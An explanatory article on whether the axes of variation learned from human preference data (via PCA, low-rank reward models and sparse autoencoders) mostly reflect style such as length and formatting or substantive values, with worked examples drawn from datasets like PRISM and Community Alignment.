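# Are the Learned Axes of Human Preference Mostly About Style?

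## Preference data, reward models and what counts as style

Companies that build chatbots train and rank them partly by asking people to compare responses. An annotator, who may be a paid rater or an ordinary user, reads two responses to the same prompt, called a response pair, and says which is better. Developers collect thousands of these votes to learn what people want. Annotators often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged every pair. They set aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference, and still found that annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

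In 2025 and 2026 several research groups tried to describe differences in people's preferences with a few axes. Each axis is a scale on which responses vary, and some people may want more of what it measures and others less. An axis might run from short answers to long ones, or from secular advice to religious advice. The same statistical methods can produce either kind, and both can be called "diverse human preferences". Whether the axes found so far mostly concern length, layout and tone is an empirical question, but whether they are mostly about style also depends on what counts as style.

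### From a vote to a score

HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, consists of simple votes between two responses. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model about any task that could be done in text. At each turn, they chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. In a separate part of the project, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The interface recorded the strength of each preference, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

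Each comparison records only which response the annotator preferred, not why. An annotator who picks the longer answer because it is longer leaves the same record as one who picks it for its good advice. The votes are also noisy. When Anthropic researchers judged a sample of the pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A reward model turns such votes into scores. It is a model that developers train to give each response a number, so that the numbers predict which response people prefer. The link between numbers and votes is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

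P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. Then the gap d is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that A wins is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

In training, the developer starts with the votes and looks for the scores that make those votes most probable under the formula, in practice by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. If A wins 73 of 100 votes against B, a score gap of about 1 fits best. A reward model is fitted to many thousands of pairs at once, and because it computes each score from the text, it can also score responses nobody has voted on.

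The same formula ranks whole chatbots. On the public website Chatbot Arena (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024), a visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models. The visitor picks a winner, calls a tie or rejects both answers as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, so reputation cannot sway it (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Each model has one score for all its answers, and a leaderboard ranks the models by these scores.

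The idea of preference axes comes from the last step inside a reward model. A language model first converts the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text (4,096 of them in one common model). The reward model then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that the weights define a direction in the space of embeddings, and that a response scores higher the further it lies along that direction.

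A standard reward model has one such direction for everybody. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the votes but isn't part of the model's input. They proved that a model fitted in this way ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability, across all voters, that a response beats the alternatives. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of a population in which 60% want direct answers and 40% want caveats. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their votes scores the direct answer 0.41 points higher, just as it would if every annotator chose the direct answer six times in ten. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that real reward models favoured one response about as firmly on pairs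 where people were divided as on pairs where people agreed, even after training on every individual vote.

### Three meanings of an axis

"Axis of preference variation" can mean several things, and Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) distinguish three of them in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. *Measurable* preferences are the ways in which the two responses in a pair differ. For example, votes can reveal something about tradition only if, in some pairs, one response appeals to tradition and the other does not. *Expressed* preferences are the features that predict which response wins on average. *Subjective* features are those whose effect varies between annotators. Movva and colleagues estimate a separate slope for each annotator, meaning the weight that person puts on the feature, and then calculate the standard deviation of the slopes, written τ.

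A small invented example shows how much these can differ. Four annotators judge responses that vary in length and political leaning. Each annotator has a weight for length and a weight for leaning, which are positive if they prefer longer or more left-wing responses and negative if they prefer the opposite.

| | Weight on length | Weight on left-wing leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 |
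| Chloe | 1 | −1 |
| Dev | 1 | −1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **0** |
| **Slope spread (τ)** | **0** | **1** |

If two responses differ only by one unit of length, the Bradley–Terry formula gives Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev each a 73% probability of picking the longer one. If the responses differ only in politics, Ana and Ben pick the left-wing one 73% of the time and Chloe and Dev pick it 27% of the time, for an average of 50%. From the same votes, a researcher who studies averages will correctly report that length matters a great deal and politics not at all, while a researcher who studies disagreement will correctly report the reverse.

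Neither result depends on how common a difference is among the responses. If half the responses used British spelling and half American, and none of the four annotators cared, spelling could be one of the easiest differences for an algorithm to detect without affecting any votes.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, build the distinction into their reward model. They write the weights of annotator u as

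w(u) = w̄ + δ(u)

where w̄ is common to the whole population and δ(u) is that person's departure from it. In the example w̄ is (1, 0), with length listed first. The departure is (0, 1) for Ana and Ben and (0, −1) for Chloe and Dev. Ana's full weights are the sum, (1, 1), and there is a trap in this. Anyone who inspects the four full sets of weights will find length in every one of them, and may conclude that length is a large part of what makes each annotator individual. It is what they have in common. Only the departures show what separates them.

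Strictly speaking, an axis describes differences between people only if annotators give it different weights. Much published work does not study such differences. Luo and colleagues, for instance, derived their axes from 550,000 pairs that mixed human votes with labels from a GPT model, using a method (explained in the next section) that ignores who cast each vote. Their axes may well separate humorous responses from dry ones, but they cannot by themselves show that some people want humour and others do not.

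### Which data record who voted

Five datasets supply most of the evidence, and they differ in how much they reveal about individuals.

- **HH-RLHF** holds about 169,000 comparisons of chatbot responses by 115 crowdworkers.
- **PRISM**, from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, contains the ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to responses from 21 models, often in conversations about values or controversial subjects.
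- **Community Alignment**, from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, has about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among responses that a model had written to represent diverse values.
- **Chatbot Arena**, later LMArena and now simply Arena, collects blind votes from the public on prompts that the voters write themselves.
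- **Stanford Human Preferences** consists of 385,000 pairs of human-written Reddit comments, and according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), it counts a comment as preferred if it appeared later than its rival and still earned a higher score.

HH-RLHF does not record which worker cast which vote, and a Reddit score combines many people's votes, so neither can show that one annotator's weights differ from another's. Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per person, which is very little data for estimating anyone's tastes. The remaining datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, have more data per person, with medians of 19 and 67 comparisons per annotator, respectively. But PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so two people never judge the same responses, and their votes may differ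 because they asked different things. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

PRISM's participants also filled in a survey, and their answers resemble the two columns of the invented example. They rated the importance of various qualities in a chatbot from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Participants thus agreed that facts matter but differed widely on whether a chatbot should reflect their values. The survey is weak evidence about the axes of their votes, however, because Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between participants' survey answers and the reasons they later gave for choosing responses.

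### What counts as style

In ordinary speech, "style" can mean anything from bullet points to hedging. Most of the differences that matter here fall into four narrower classes.

| Class | What varies | Prompt | One response | The other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface style | Length, headings, lists, bold text, emojis | Is a gold or a silver necklace the better gift? | 356 words, with a numbered list of factors | 53 words |
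| Manner | Tone, warmth, formality, humour | How do I get red wine out of a carpet? | "Blot the stain with cold water. Do not rub." | "Oh no, the poor carpet! Blot it with cold water, and no rubbing!" |
| Stance | How far the response commits itself: hedging, directness, neutrality, refusal | Suggest ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | Apologises and declines | Calls the question fascinating and starts to answer it |
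| Substantive values | What the response treats as good, right or important | I'm struggling with a loss | Hopes that the user's faith will bring strength | Reminds the user that healing takes time |

The necklace and video game examples are real cases from Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Zhang, Milli and colleagues use the bereaved user as an illustration, and the carpet example is invented. Some disagreements fit none of the classes, such as when a prompt has two sensible readings or when one annotator notices a factual error that the other misses.

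A response that argues for a higher minimum wage differs in stance from one that sets out both sides without choosing. Stance in this sense is unrelated to left and right, so responses that argue for and against the increase differ in substantive values, as the political leanings in the four-annotator example did.

Researchers disagree about whether stance counts as style. Zhang, Wang and colleagues keep refusals out of their category of response style, which covers verbosity, format, complexity and aesthetic taste. Movva and colleagues mention refusal alongside style and tone when they contrast PRISM with the more value-laden variety in Community Alignment. Gârbacea goes furthest toward treating stance as a matter of values, suggesting that a user who likes responses that admit uncertainty may value epistemic humility, and that one who likes confident answers may have a different relationship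 to authority. A later section considers who is right. The classification can greatly change how much of preference is attributed to style. If ten features divide annotators, with five belonging to surface style or manner, three to stance and two to substantive values, then style accounts for five of the ten when stance is counted under values and eight when it is counted under style.

### Why the difference matters

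Movva and colleagues suggest adapting a chatbot to each user's taste in formatting but not to their politics, since bullet points carry little risk and a model that echoes its user's politics may help create an echo chamber. This is sensible advice, but developers can follow it only if they can tell whether a learned axis reflects style or substance. An axis that seems to measure a preference for brevity may also capture a preference for fewer caveats, so a user who wanted shorter medical answers could get answers that omit warnings.

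Claims that a model serves plural values face the opposite difficulty, because the differing preferences it learns may only be about style. Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue that every strategy for serving people whose values conflict depends on first learning their differing preferences. A reward model that learns who likes lists and who likes paragraphs has done this, and it may predict individual votes better as a result, but it is no better at predicting which bereaved users would welcome a mention of faith.

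The harm from getting it wrong also depends on what people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its users' votes. Most of the users come from well-off families and vote against responses that discuss the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. A poorer student who never hears of the grant may not find out how to pay for college, which is a much greater loss than getting bullet points when you prefer paragraphs.

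## How axes of variation are computed

The main methods for finding axes all start by subtracting a language model's embedding of one response in a pair from its embedding of the other, which gives a list of numbers that describes how the responses differ. PCA finds patterns in these differences. Low-rank models fit a set of weights to each annotator's votes, and sparse autoencoders break the differences into a few features that people can describe in words. The choice of method determines whether the axes can describe disagreement between people or only differences between responses.

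### Principal component analysis

Each response pair is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each number in the embedding. PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that has the most remaining variation, and so on until there are as many directions as dimensions.

Luo and colleagues used PCA to build what they call Decomposed Reward Models. They ran their 550,000 pairs through a fixed language model and computed for each pair

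z = e(chosen) − e(rejected)

where e is the embedding of a response together with its prompt. PCA on these differences gave 2,048 or more directions, depending on the model. Each direction can serve as the weights of a reward model. To adapt to a new user, the researchers took the 100 directions with the most variation, tested each on a handful of that user's votes and added them up with weights. The weight of a direction is proportional to exp(−L), where L is its average error on those votes, so the directions that predict the user's choices best count most.

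In the PCA step, a vote decides only which embedding to subtract from which. Had the annotator chosen the other response, z would have been −z. PCA works from the matrix Σ = E[zzᵀ], where E means the average over all pairs, and each entry records how two coordinates vary together. Flipping a vote has no effect on this matrix:

(−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ

Reversing every vote in the dataset, or replacing each one with a coin toss, would leave the matrix and the axes unchanged. For a similar reason, PCA does not show which end of an axis people prefer, and Luo and colleagues note that both w and −w need considering.

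Votes can affect the axes only through centring. PCA normally centres the data first, by subtracting the average difference μ = E[z] from every point. The matrix then becomes E[zzᵀ] − μμᵀ, and μ depends on which response won each pair. In an invented example with four pairs, one response in each pair is 4 units longer than the other. The longer response is 1 unit further left politically in two of the pairs and 1 unit further right in the other two.

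| | All votes go to the longer response | Votes split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along length, uncentred | 16 | 16 |
| Variance along leaning, uncentred | 1 | 1 |
| Average difference μ (length, leaning) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Variance along length, centred | 0 | 16 |
| Variance along leaning, centred | 1 | 1 |

Without centring, length is the first axis whether annotators all prefer longer responses or split evenly. With centring, length disappears from the axes if they all prefer longer responses but stays first if they split evenly. An even split can come from two camps with opposite tastes or from people who vote at random. PCA gives the same axes for both because it doesn't use the annotators' identities, so a length axis doesn't show that annotators have opposing tastes. Real votes are also far from unanimous. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, centring removes only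 4% of the variance along length. The axes therefore almost entirely describe how the responses differ, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences.

#### Does preference learning lead to the same directions?

Luo and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect more from PCA. In the June 2025 version of their paper, they consider a reward model with one direction w, which maximises

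J(w) = E[log σ(wᵀz)] − λ‖w‖²

Here wᵀz is the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the last term penalises large weights (λ is positive). At the maximum the slope of J is zero, so

E[(1 − σ(wᵀz)) z] = 2λw

For small score gaps, 1 − σ(x) is approximately 1/2 + cx, where c is a constant. Luo and colleagues substitute this into the equation, assume that the data are centred and obtain

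Σw = (2λ/c) w

This is the equation for an eigenvector, a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. PCA finds the eigenvectors of Σ, so the reward model and PCA would appear to find the same directions.

The paper does not specify the sign of c, and this creates a problem. At zero, σ has a slope of 1/4, so 1 − σ has a slope of −1/4 and c is −1/4. The equation becomes Σw = −8λw. The eigenvalues of Σ are variances, so they cannot be negative. The only solution is therefore w = 0, a reward model that gives every response the same score.

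The exact equation gives the same result, because J has a single peak and centring sets its slope at w = 0, which is E[z]/2, to zero, so the peak is at w = 0. A reward model of this kind learns from the average difference between winners and losers, which the derivation assumes is zero. Fixing the length of w, as Luo and colleagues do at the start of their argument, rules out the zero solution and leads to eigenvectors. For small score gaps, though, the best eigenvector is the one with the *least* variance, which PCA ranks last.

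Keeping the average difference in the calculation gives, under the same approximation,

w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹μ

where I is the identity matrix. This direction follows μ, the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, but gives less weight to directions along which responses vary a lot. It coincides with one of PCA's directions only if μ happens to lie along that direction.

Luo and colleagues say that the link is approximate and that the two methods are not equivalent. Their method can work without this link, because any direction is a weighted sum of PCA's directions. But the same is true of any other complete set of perpendicular directions, so the derivation gives no reason to think that PCA's directions are the natural units of preference.

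#### Why the first direction still predicts preferences

The first direction predicted preferences well. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, it picked the better response 73.5% of the time with one base model and 86.9% with another. A reward model trained on the same votes scored 73.3% and 86.2%. A survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), accordingly describes the first direction as aligned with the majority preference.

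The embeddings probably explain this. Both base models were reward models already trained on preferences, which would tend to separate good and bad responses in the embedding space. Quality, as judged in the earlier votes, could then be the largest difference between responses, and PCA would find it with almost no information from the new votes.

A user's own votes are used only in the last step, to set the weights. Luo and colleagues tested this step on benchmark categories such as humour and scientific rigour, which stood in for users with different tastes. With the smaller reward model as a base and five examples from each category, a weighted mix of PCA directions averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 71% for the single trained direction. A mix of 100 random directions reached 85%, so most of the gain came from reweighting many directions, not from using PCA to choose them. With the larger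 model, random directions helped less or not at all.

### Low-rank models with weights for each annotator

Other researchers keep track of who voted. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapted a technique from recommender systems, which suggest films or products. It starts with a table that has a row for each person, a column for each item and mostly empty cells. Researchers fill the gaps by assuming that everyone's tastes are mixtures of a few underlying patterns. A chatbot can produce far too many responses for each to have its own column, so Bose and colleagues compute the patterns from embeddings. The score that annotator u gives to response y to prompt x is

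r(u) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w(u)

In this formula, e(x, y) is the embedding, typically 4,096 numbers. V is a table with 4,096 rows and K columns, and each column is a direction in the embedding space. All annotators share V. Only w(u), a list of K weights with one for each column, is specific to each annotator.

Keeping K small makes personal weights feasible. A typical PRISM participant made far too few comparisons to estimate 4,096 weights. With K = 8, each person has only eight, and everyone's comparisons help determine V. Such models are called low-rank because they represent all the annotators' tastes in a few dimensions.

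Training adjusts V and all the weights together to maximize the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the votes people cast. For a new user, Bose and colleagues hold V fixed and fit only the K weights from a few votes. Because the annotator's identity is part of the model, flipping one person's votes can change the axes and will usually change that person's weights.

#### Non-negative and signed weights

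LoRe's weights cannot be negative, and each person's weights add up to 1, so the model treats every annotator as a blend of K typical annotators, say 70% of one and 30% of another. With a single column, everyone has a weight of 1 and therefore the same preferences. If one column rewards long responses, the model can't represent a person who dislikes them by giving that column a weight of −1. It needs another column that rewards short responses.

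Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights in Reward Basis Decomposition, and they compared it with LoRe, which uses only non-negative weights. They tested both on 60 simulated users who judged the same responses and often had opposite tastes. With one column each, LoRe predicted 51% of the votes it had not trained on, which is about chance, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 89%. LoRe needed a second column to reach 89%. The number of columns in a model therefore doesn't measure how many ways people differ, since it also depends on whether weights can be negative.

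*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) also uses signed weights. In its method, PReF, a neural network computes the K pattern scores directly from the prompt and response. Fitting the network and the personal weights together is unstable because the best value of each depends on the other. PReF therefore starts with a table of votes, with a row for each annotator and a column for each response pair, and extracts its main patterns by singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. It then refines the result by maximising the probability of the votes.

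PReF differs from Luo and colleagues' use of PCA in what goes into the table. Two annotators who vote in opposite ways have opposite rows in PReF's table, so disagreement affects the patterns from the start. But PReF needs training data in which several people have judged the same pairs, which PRISM lacks because it has one annotator per prompt. To estimate a new user's weights, PReF chooses each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about them, and Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 answers are enough.

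#### Why a single column has no fixed meaning

If a model has signed weights, we can't say definitively whether each axis of human preference, or column of V, concerns style or values, because quite different sets of columns can describe the same annotators equally well. Two such sets exist for Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, the four invented annotators, who all like long responses and split evenly over politics.

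| | First version of V | Second version of V |
|---|---|---|
| Column 1 | Length | Length plus left-wing leaning |
| Column 2 | Left-wing leaning | Length minus left-wing leaning |
| Weights of Ana and Ben | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Weights of Chloe and Dev | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Direction that all four share | Length | Length |
| Departures from it | Left-wing leaning, plus or minus | Left-wing leaning, plus or minus |

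Both versions give the same score for each annotator's rating of each response, so we could not tell them apart by collecting more votes. The first version has one purely stylistic column and one purely political column, while both columns of the second mix style and politics. A researcher who inspected the second version's columns might conclude that style and politics are inseparable.

The general rule is that V can become VR, for any invertible K × K matrix R, as long as every w(u) becomes R⁻¹w(u). The two changes cancel:

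(VR)(R⁻¹w(u)) = V w(u)

Eldagla and colleagues point out that, as a result, a suitable choice of R can give a column almost any similarity to a concept such as "formatting" without changing any predictions. Shenfeld and colleagues ran into the same problem during training, where it let the weights grow very large. They added a penalty on large weights, which stabilises the fit but doesn't pick out one set of columns, because rotating the columns and weights together leaves the size of the weights unchanged.

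LoRe's restrictions rule out many of these changes, but not all. The second version in the table satisfies them. So does a third version, whose columns are length plus *twice* the leaning and length minus twice the leaning. In that version, Ana's weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and Chloe's are 1/4 and 3/4.

#### The shared direction and the departures

The last two rows of the table are the same in both versions because the direction that the annotators share, Vw̄, and each person's departure from it, Vδ(u), don't depend on the choice of columns. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only directions that don't depend on this choice.

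Separating the two parts takes one more decision. Adding something to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ(u) changes no scores, so the votes alone cannot say where the shared part ends. Eldagla and colleagues add two penalties to the training objective:

λ₁‖Vw̄‖² + λ₂ × (average of ‖Vδ(u)‖² over annotators)

For PRISM and Community Alignment, λ₁ is 0.01 and λ₂ is 10. At the best fit, the average departure is then λ₁/λ₂, or one thousandth, of the shared direction, so the shared direction is almost exactly the average of all the annotators' directions. Because the penalty on departures is heavy, an annotator with few votes will end up close to that average unless those votes point strongly in another direction.

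In Movva and colleagues' terms, the shared direction captures expressed preferences and the departures from it capture subjective ones. To turn the departures into axes, Eldagla and colleagues suggest using PCA again, this time with each point representing a person. They would then rotate the resulting axes with varimax, a standard procedure that makes them easier to interpret. For Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, this gives a single axis, political leaning, no matter how much the responses differ in length.

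Researchers test whether the fitted departures are real by predicting votes held out from fitting. Badly formatted data can make this test misleading. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released by Bose and colleagues stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses reached the language model with extra brackets and quotation marks. The model could predict about 98% of held-out votes from this punctuation, and all the columns of V converged on the one direction that detected it, which had nothing to do with what anybody preferred. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell to about 59%.

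### Sparse autoencoders and a slope for each annotator

Movva and colleagues wanted axes that a person could understand. Their paper, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, introduces a method of the same name that analyzes the differences between responses before it uses the votes.

The first step uses a sparse autoencoder. Movva and colleagues subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A, which gives 1,536 numbers. The autoencoder converts these into 32 feature values, sets all but about four to zero, and rebuilds the original numbers from the few that remain. It is trained to match the original numbers as closely as possible. Since only about four features can describe any one pair, each tends to represent a specific difference that recurs across many pairs, such as the use of emojis.

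The order of the responses is random, and this step does not use the votes. A feature's sign shows which response has more of the quality. For emojis, a positive value means A has more, a negative value means B has more, and zero means the feature is not used to describe the pair. Standard autoencoders do not allow negative values, and in early trials they wasted features by learning one for "more emojis in A" and another for "more emojis in B".

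PCA produces a much less readable list of features than an autoencoder does. Its directions must be at right angles to each other, and a typical response pair has a nonzero value on every one, whereas an autoencoder's features can overlap in meaning and are mostly zero. Movva and colleagues tried both methods on seven datasets and had a language model describe each feature in words. On average, the descriptions passed a statistical test of accuracy for about 20 of the autoencoder's 32 features and only 5 of PCA's.

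However, the number 32 was the researchers' choice. On Community Alignment, 24 of 32 features were clearly distinct from one another, compared with 72 of 128. The larger set had more redundant features and predicted votes no better across the seven datasets. The fraction of features that concern style therefore depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the differences.

#### From features to average preferences

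The votes come in with a regression, which Movva and colleagues run separately for each feature:

P(A beats B) = σ(α + βf + γℓ)

Here f is the value of the feature for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α allows for a general tendency to pick the first response. The slope β measures how much the feature affects the vote on average. If β is 0.4 and the responses are otherwise evenly matched, raising the feature by one standard deviation increases A's chance of winning from 50% to 60%.

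The term γℓ controls for length. Responses with headings and lists also tend to be long, so without this term, the β for a formatting feature would include some of the effect of length. With it, β reflects only what the feature adds between responses of equal length. This is the right choice for someone who already knows that length matters and wants to find out what else does. It is a drawback for judging how much of preference is about style, because it removes the most obvious element of style from the comparison. Movva and colleagues note that without the control, features resembling length appear among the preferences.

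To check how much the features capture, the researchers predicted votes from all 32 together and scored the predictions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Given one pair that A won and another that B won, AUC is the probability that the model gives A a higher chance of winning in the first pair than in the second. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The features averaged 0.672 over five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that the researchers fine-tuned on the votes. The features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, even though only four are active per pair.

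The results behind this average differ greatly between datasets. On Arena the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so a short list of features predicts the votes nearly as well as the reward model does. On HH-RLHF the scores were 0.587 and 0.789, so the list lacks most of what predicts the votes. Movva and colleagues suggest that some of the missing information concerns how well a response fits its prompt, since their embeddings cover only the responses. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so the results describe preferences on more subjective prompts. Because the regression gives all annotators the same slope, it cannot identify which features annotators disagree about, even with a perfect AUC.

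#### From average preferences to disagreement

For disagreement, Movva and colleagues let the slope vary from person to person:

P(A beats B) = σ(α + β(u)f + γℓ), where β(u) ~ N(β, τ²)

The second part means the annotators' slopes follow a bell curve with average β and standard deviation τ, the slope spread. If β and τ are both 0.3, most people like the feature, but about 16% have a negative slope and prefer responses with less of it.

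Movva and colleagues fit a separate regression for each annotator, note how uncertain each slope is, and combine the results as a medical researcher might combine several clinical trials. Roughly, they subtract the variance due to chance from the total variance of the slopes. Without this correction, τ would be too large, because slopes estimated from a limited number of votes differ by chance even when people have identical tastes. If the estimated slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the typical error of each is 0.4, then τ is about √(0.25 − 0.16), or 0.3.

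This requires many votes per person, and of the seven datasets only Community Alignment had enough. As a check, the researchers randomly split the annotators with at least 200 votes into two halves and estimated τ separately in each. The two rankings of features by τ had a correlation of 0.77, which is high enough to trust the broad order but not every position.

Length has no τ of its own because it is a control, not one of the 32 features. If some annotators love long answers and others hate them, that disagreement will show up only to the extent that one of the features also reflects it.

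### What each method can show about disagreement

A low-rank model can detect disagreement along any direction in the embedding space that its K columns can express, but the directions it finds have no names. The slope model's results are easy to read because it starts with named features, but it can detect disagreement only about those features.

| Method | What an axis describes | What it can show about disagreement | What it cannot show |
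|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on embedding differences | How responses differ | Which differences people might disagree about | Whether anyone does disagree about them |
| LoRe and PReF | A pattern from which the model builds each annotator's tastes | Which annotators have similar or opposite tastes | What any one column means by itself |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | What annotators share, and how each departs from it | The directions in which people depart from the average | What those directions mean in words, without a further step |
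| Sparse autoencoder with one slope for everyone | A describable difference and its average effect on votes | Nothing directly, since opposite tastes can cancel out | Whether an average near zero reflects indifference or two opposing camps |
| Sparse autoencoder with a slope for each annotator | How much the weight on a describable feature varies | Which listed features divide people, and by how much | Disagreement about length itself, or about anything missing from the list |

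## How the choice of responses limits what annotators can disagree about

Two people who disagree about religion may prefer the same response when both options are secular. The people who build a dataset therefore largely determine which disagreements it can reveal when they choose which models write the responses and what instructions to give them.

The responses that annotators compare usually differ because of chance. A language model writes by repeatedly picking one of the likely next words at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. Researchers call this temperature sampling. Developers send the same prompt to one model several times, or to several models, and show annotators the results. Temperature sampling reliably changes the wording of a response, but it may not change the values the response expresses.

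### How much disagreement the votes can show

In the Bradley–Terry model, a feature adds to the score gap the annotator's weight on it multiplied by the difference between the two responses. Everyone who judges a pair faces the same difference, so only their weights can make them disagree, and a larger difference makes the same weights matter more. Over many pairs this gives a rough formula, which treats features as unrelated to one another:

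visible disagreement ≈ variance of annotators' weights × variance of the feature within pairs

In an invented example, annotators differ moderately over formatting and strongly over religious content, but the responses rarely differ in religious content.

| | Formatting | Religious content |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of annotators' weights | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Variance of the feature within pairs | 1.0 | 0.05 |
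| **Visible disagreement** | **0.2** | **0.05** |

Formatting looks four times as important as religion in the votes, although people differ five times as much over religion.

A feature variance of 0.05 could mean that one pair in 20 differs by a full unit of religious content and the other 19 don't differ at all. Suppose the average weight on each feature is zero. In that one pair, an annotator whose weight is one standard deviation above average picks the religious response 73% of the time, and an annotator one standard deviation below picks it 27% of the time. The equivalent figures for formatting are 61% and 39%, which is a much milder disagreement but one that recurs in every pair.

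Individual tastes are also hard to estimate when the relevant pairs are rare. An annotator with 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, would see about three pairs that differed in religious content. An annotator with 19, the median in PRISM, would see about one, which is hardly enough to tell a real preference from chance.

If the responses varied as much in religious content as in formatting, visible disagreement about religion would rise to 1.0, five times the disagreement about formatting, and the same people would seem to differ mostly over values.

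The slope spread τ measures visible disagreement in this sense. Movva and colleagues rescale every feature to a standard deviation of 1 before fitting the slopes, so a feature that barely varies gets small slopes even if people feel strongly about it. In the example, τ would be √0.2, or 0.45, for formatting and √0.05, or 0.22, for religion. τ is the right measure for predicting votes on more responses of the same kind, but it is a misleading measure of what people disagree about unless the responses offered a fair test of each feature.

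In principle, a researcher could correct for this by dividing visible disagreement by the feature's variance, which in the example recovers the weight variances of 0.2 and 1.0. The features would need comparable units, such as the gap between a clearly religious response and a clearly secular one. When the feature's variance is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the estimate, and when the responses never differ on the feature, the correction is impossible.

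### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the responses matter in practice. Both asked annotators to talk to the model about something that was important to them or represented their values, such as religion, family or politics, but the two projects produced the responses in very different ways.

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues sent each opening prompt to four models picked at random from 21, at a temperature of 1. They told the models to keep to about 50 words so that length would not affect the ratings. As a result, PRISM can show little about who likes long answers. After the first turn, both responses came from the model that the annotator had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues found that these pairs were more alike in style and content and had closer scores. These later turns make up about 70% of all rated turns.

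Community Alignment used a single model, Llama-3.3-70B. Zhang, Milli and colleagues instructed it to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values". Because the model writes the responses together, it can make each one unlike the others. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, meaning that once a set contains one kind of response, another of the same kind becomes less likely. Annotators saw three such responses and one written without the instruction in the first turn, then four such responses in each later turn.

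Movva and colleagues ran their sparse autoencoder on both datasets to find how the responses in each pair differ. The table lists some of the features and how often each was active.

| Dataset | Feature | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying very briefly | 23% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | 22% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | 20% |
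| PRISM | Does not mention being an AI | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | 27% |
| Community Alignment | Promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of a list | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% |

Movva and colleagues conclude that PRISM response pairs differ more in style, tone and refusal, while Community Alignment pairs differ more in topic and have a fairly consistent style. They could reliably describe 23 PRISM features. Most concern stance or manner, but none identifies which side a response takes. For example, one feature is whether a response gives substantive information about abortion, but no feature distinguishes a response that defends abortion from one that opposes it. Although many PRISM conversations are about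 contested moral questions, we can therefore learn a good deal from the votes about who likes a chatbot to have opinions, but much less about which opinions they like.

Only two of Community Alignment's 31 features are plainly about layout, but several of the others are about subjects such as food, time management and outdoor activities rather than values. An annotator who prefers hiking suggestions to museum suggestions is expressing a taste in holidays, which is neither a preference about style nor a moral conviction.

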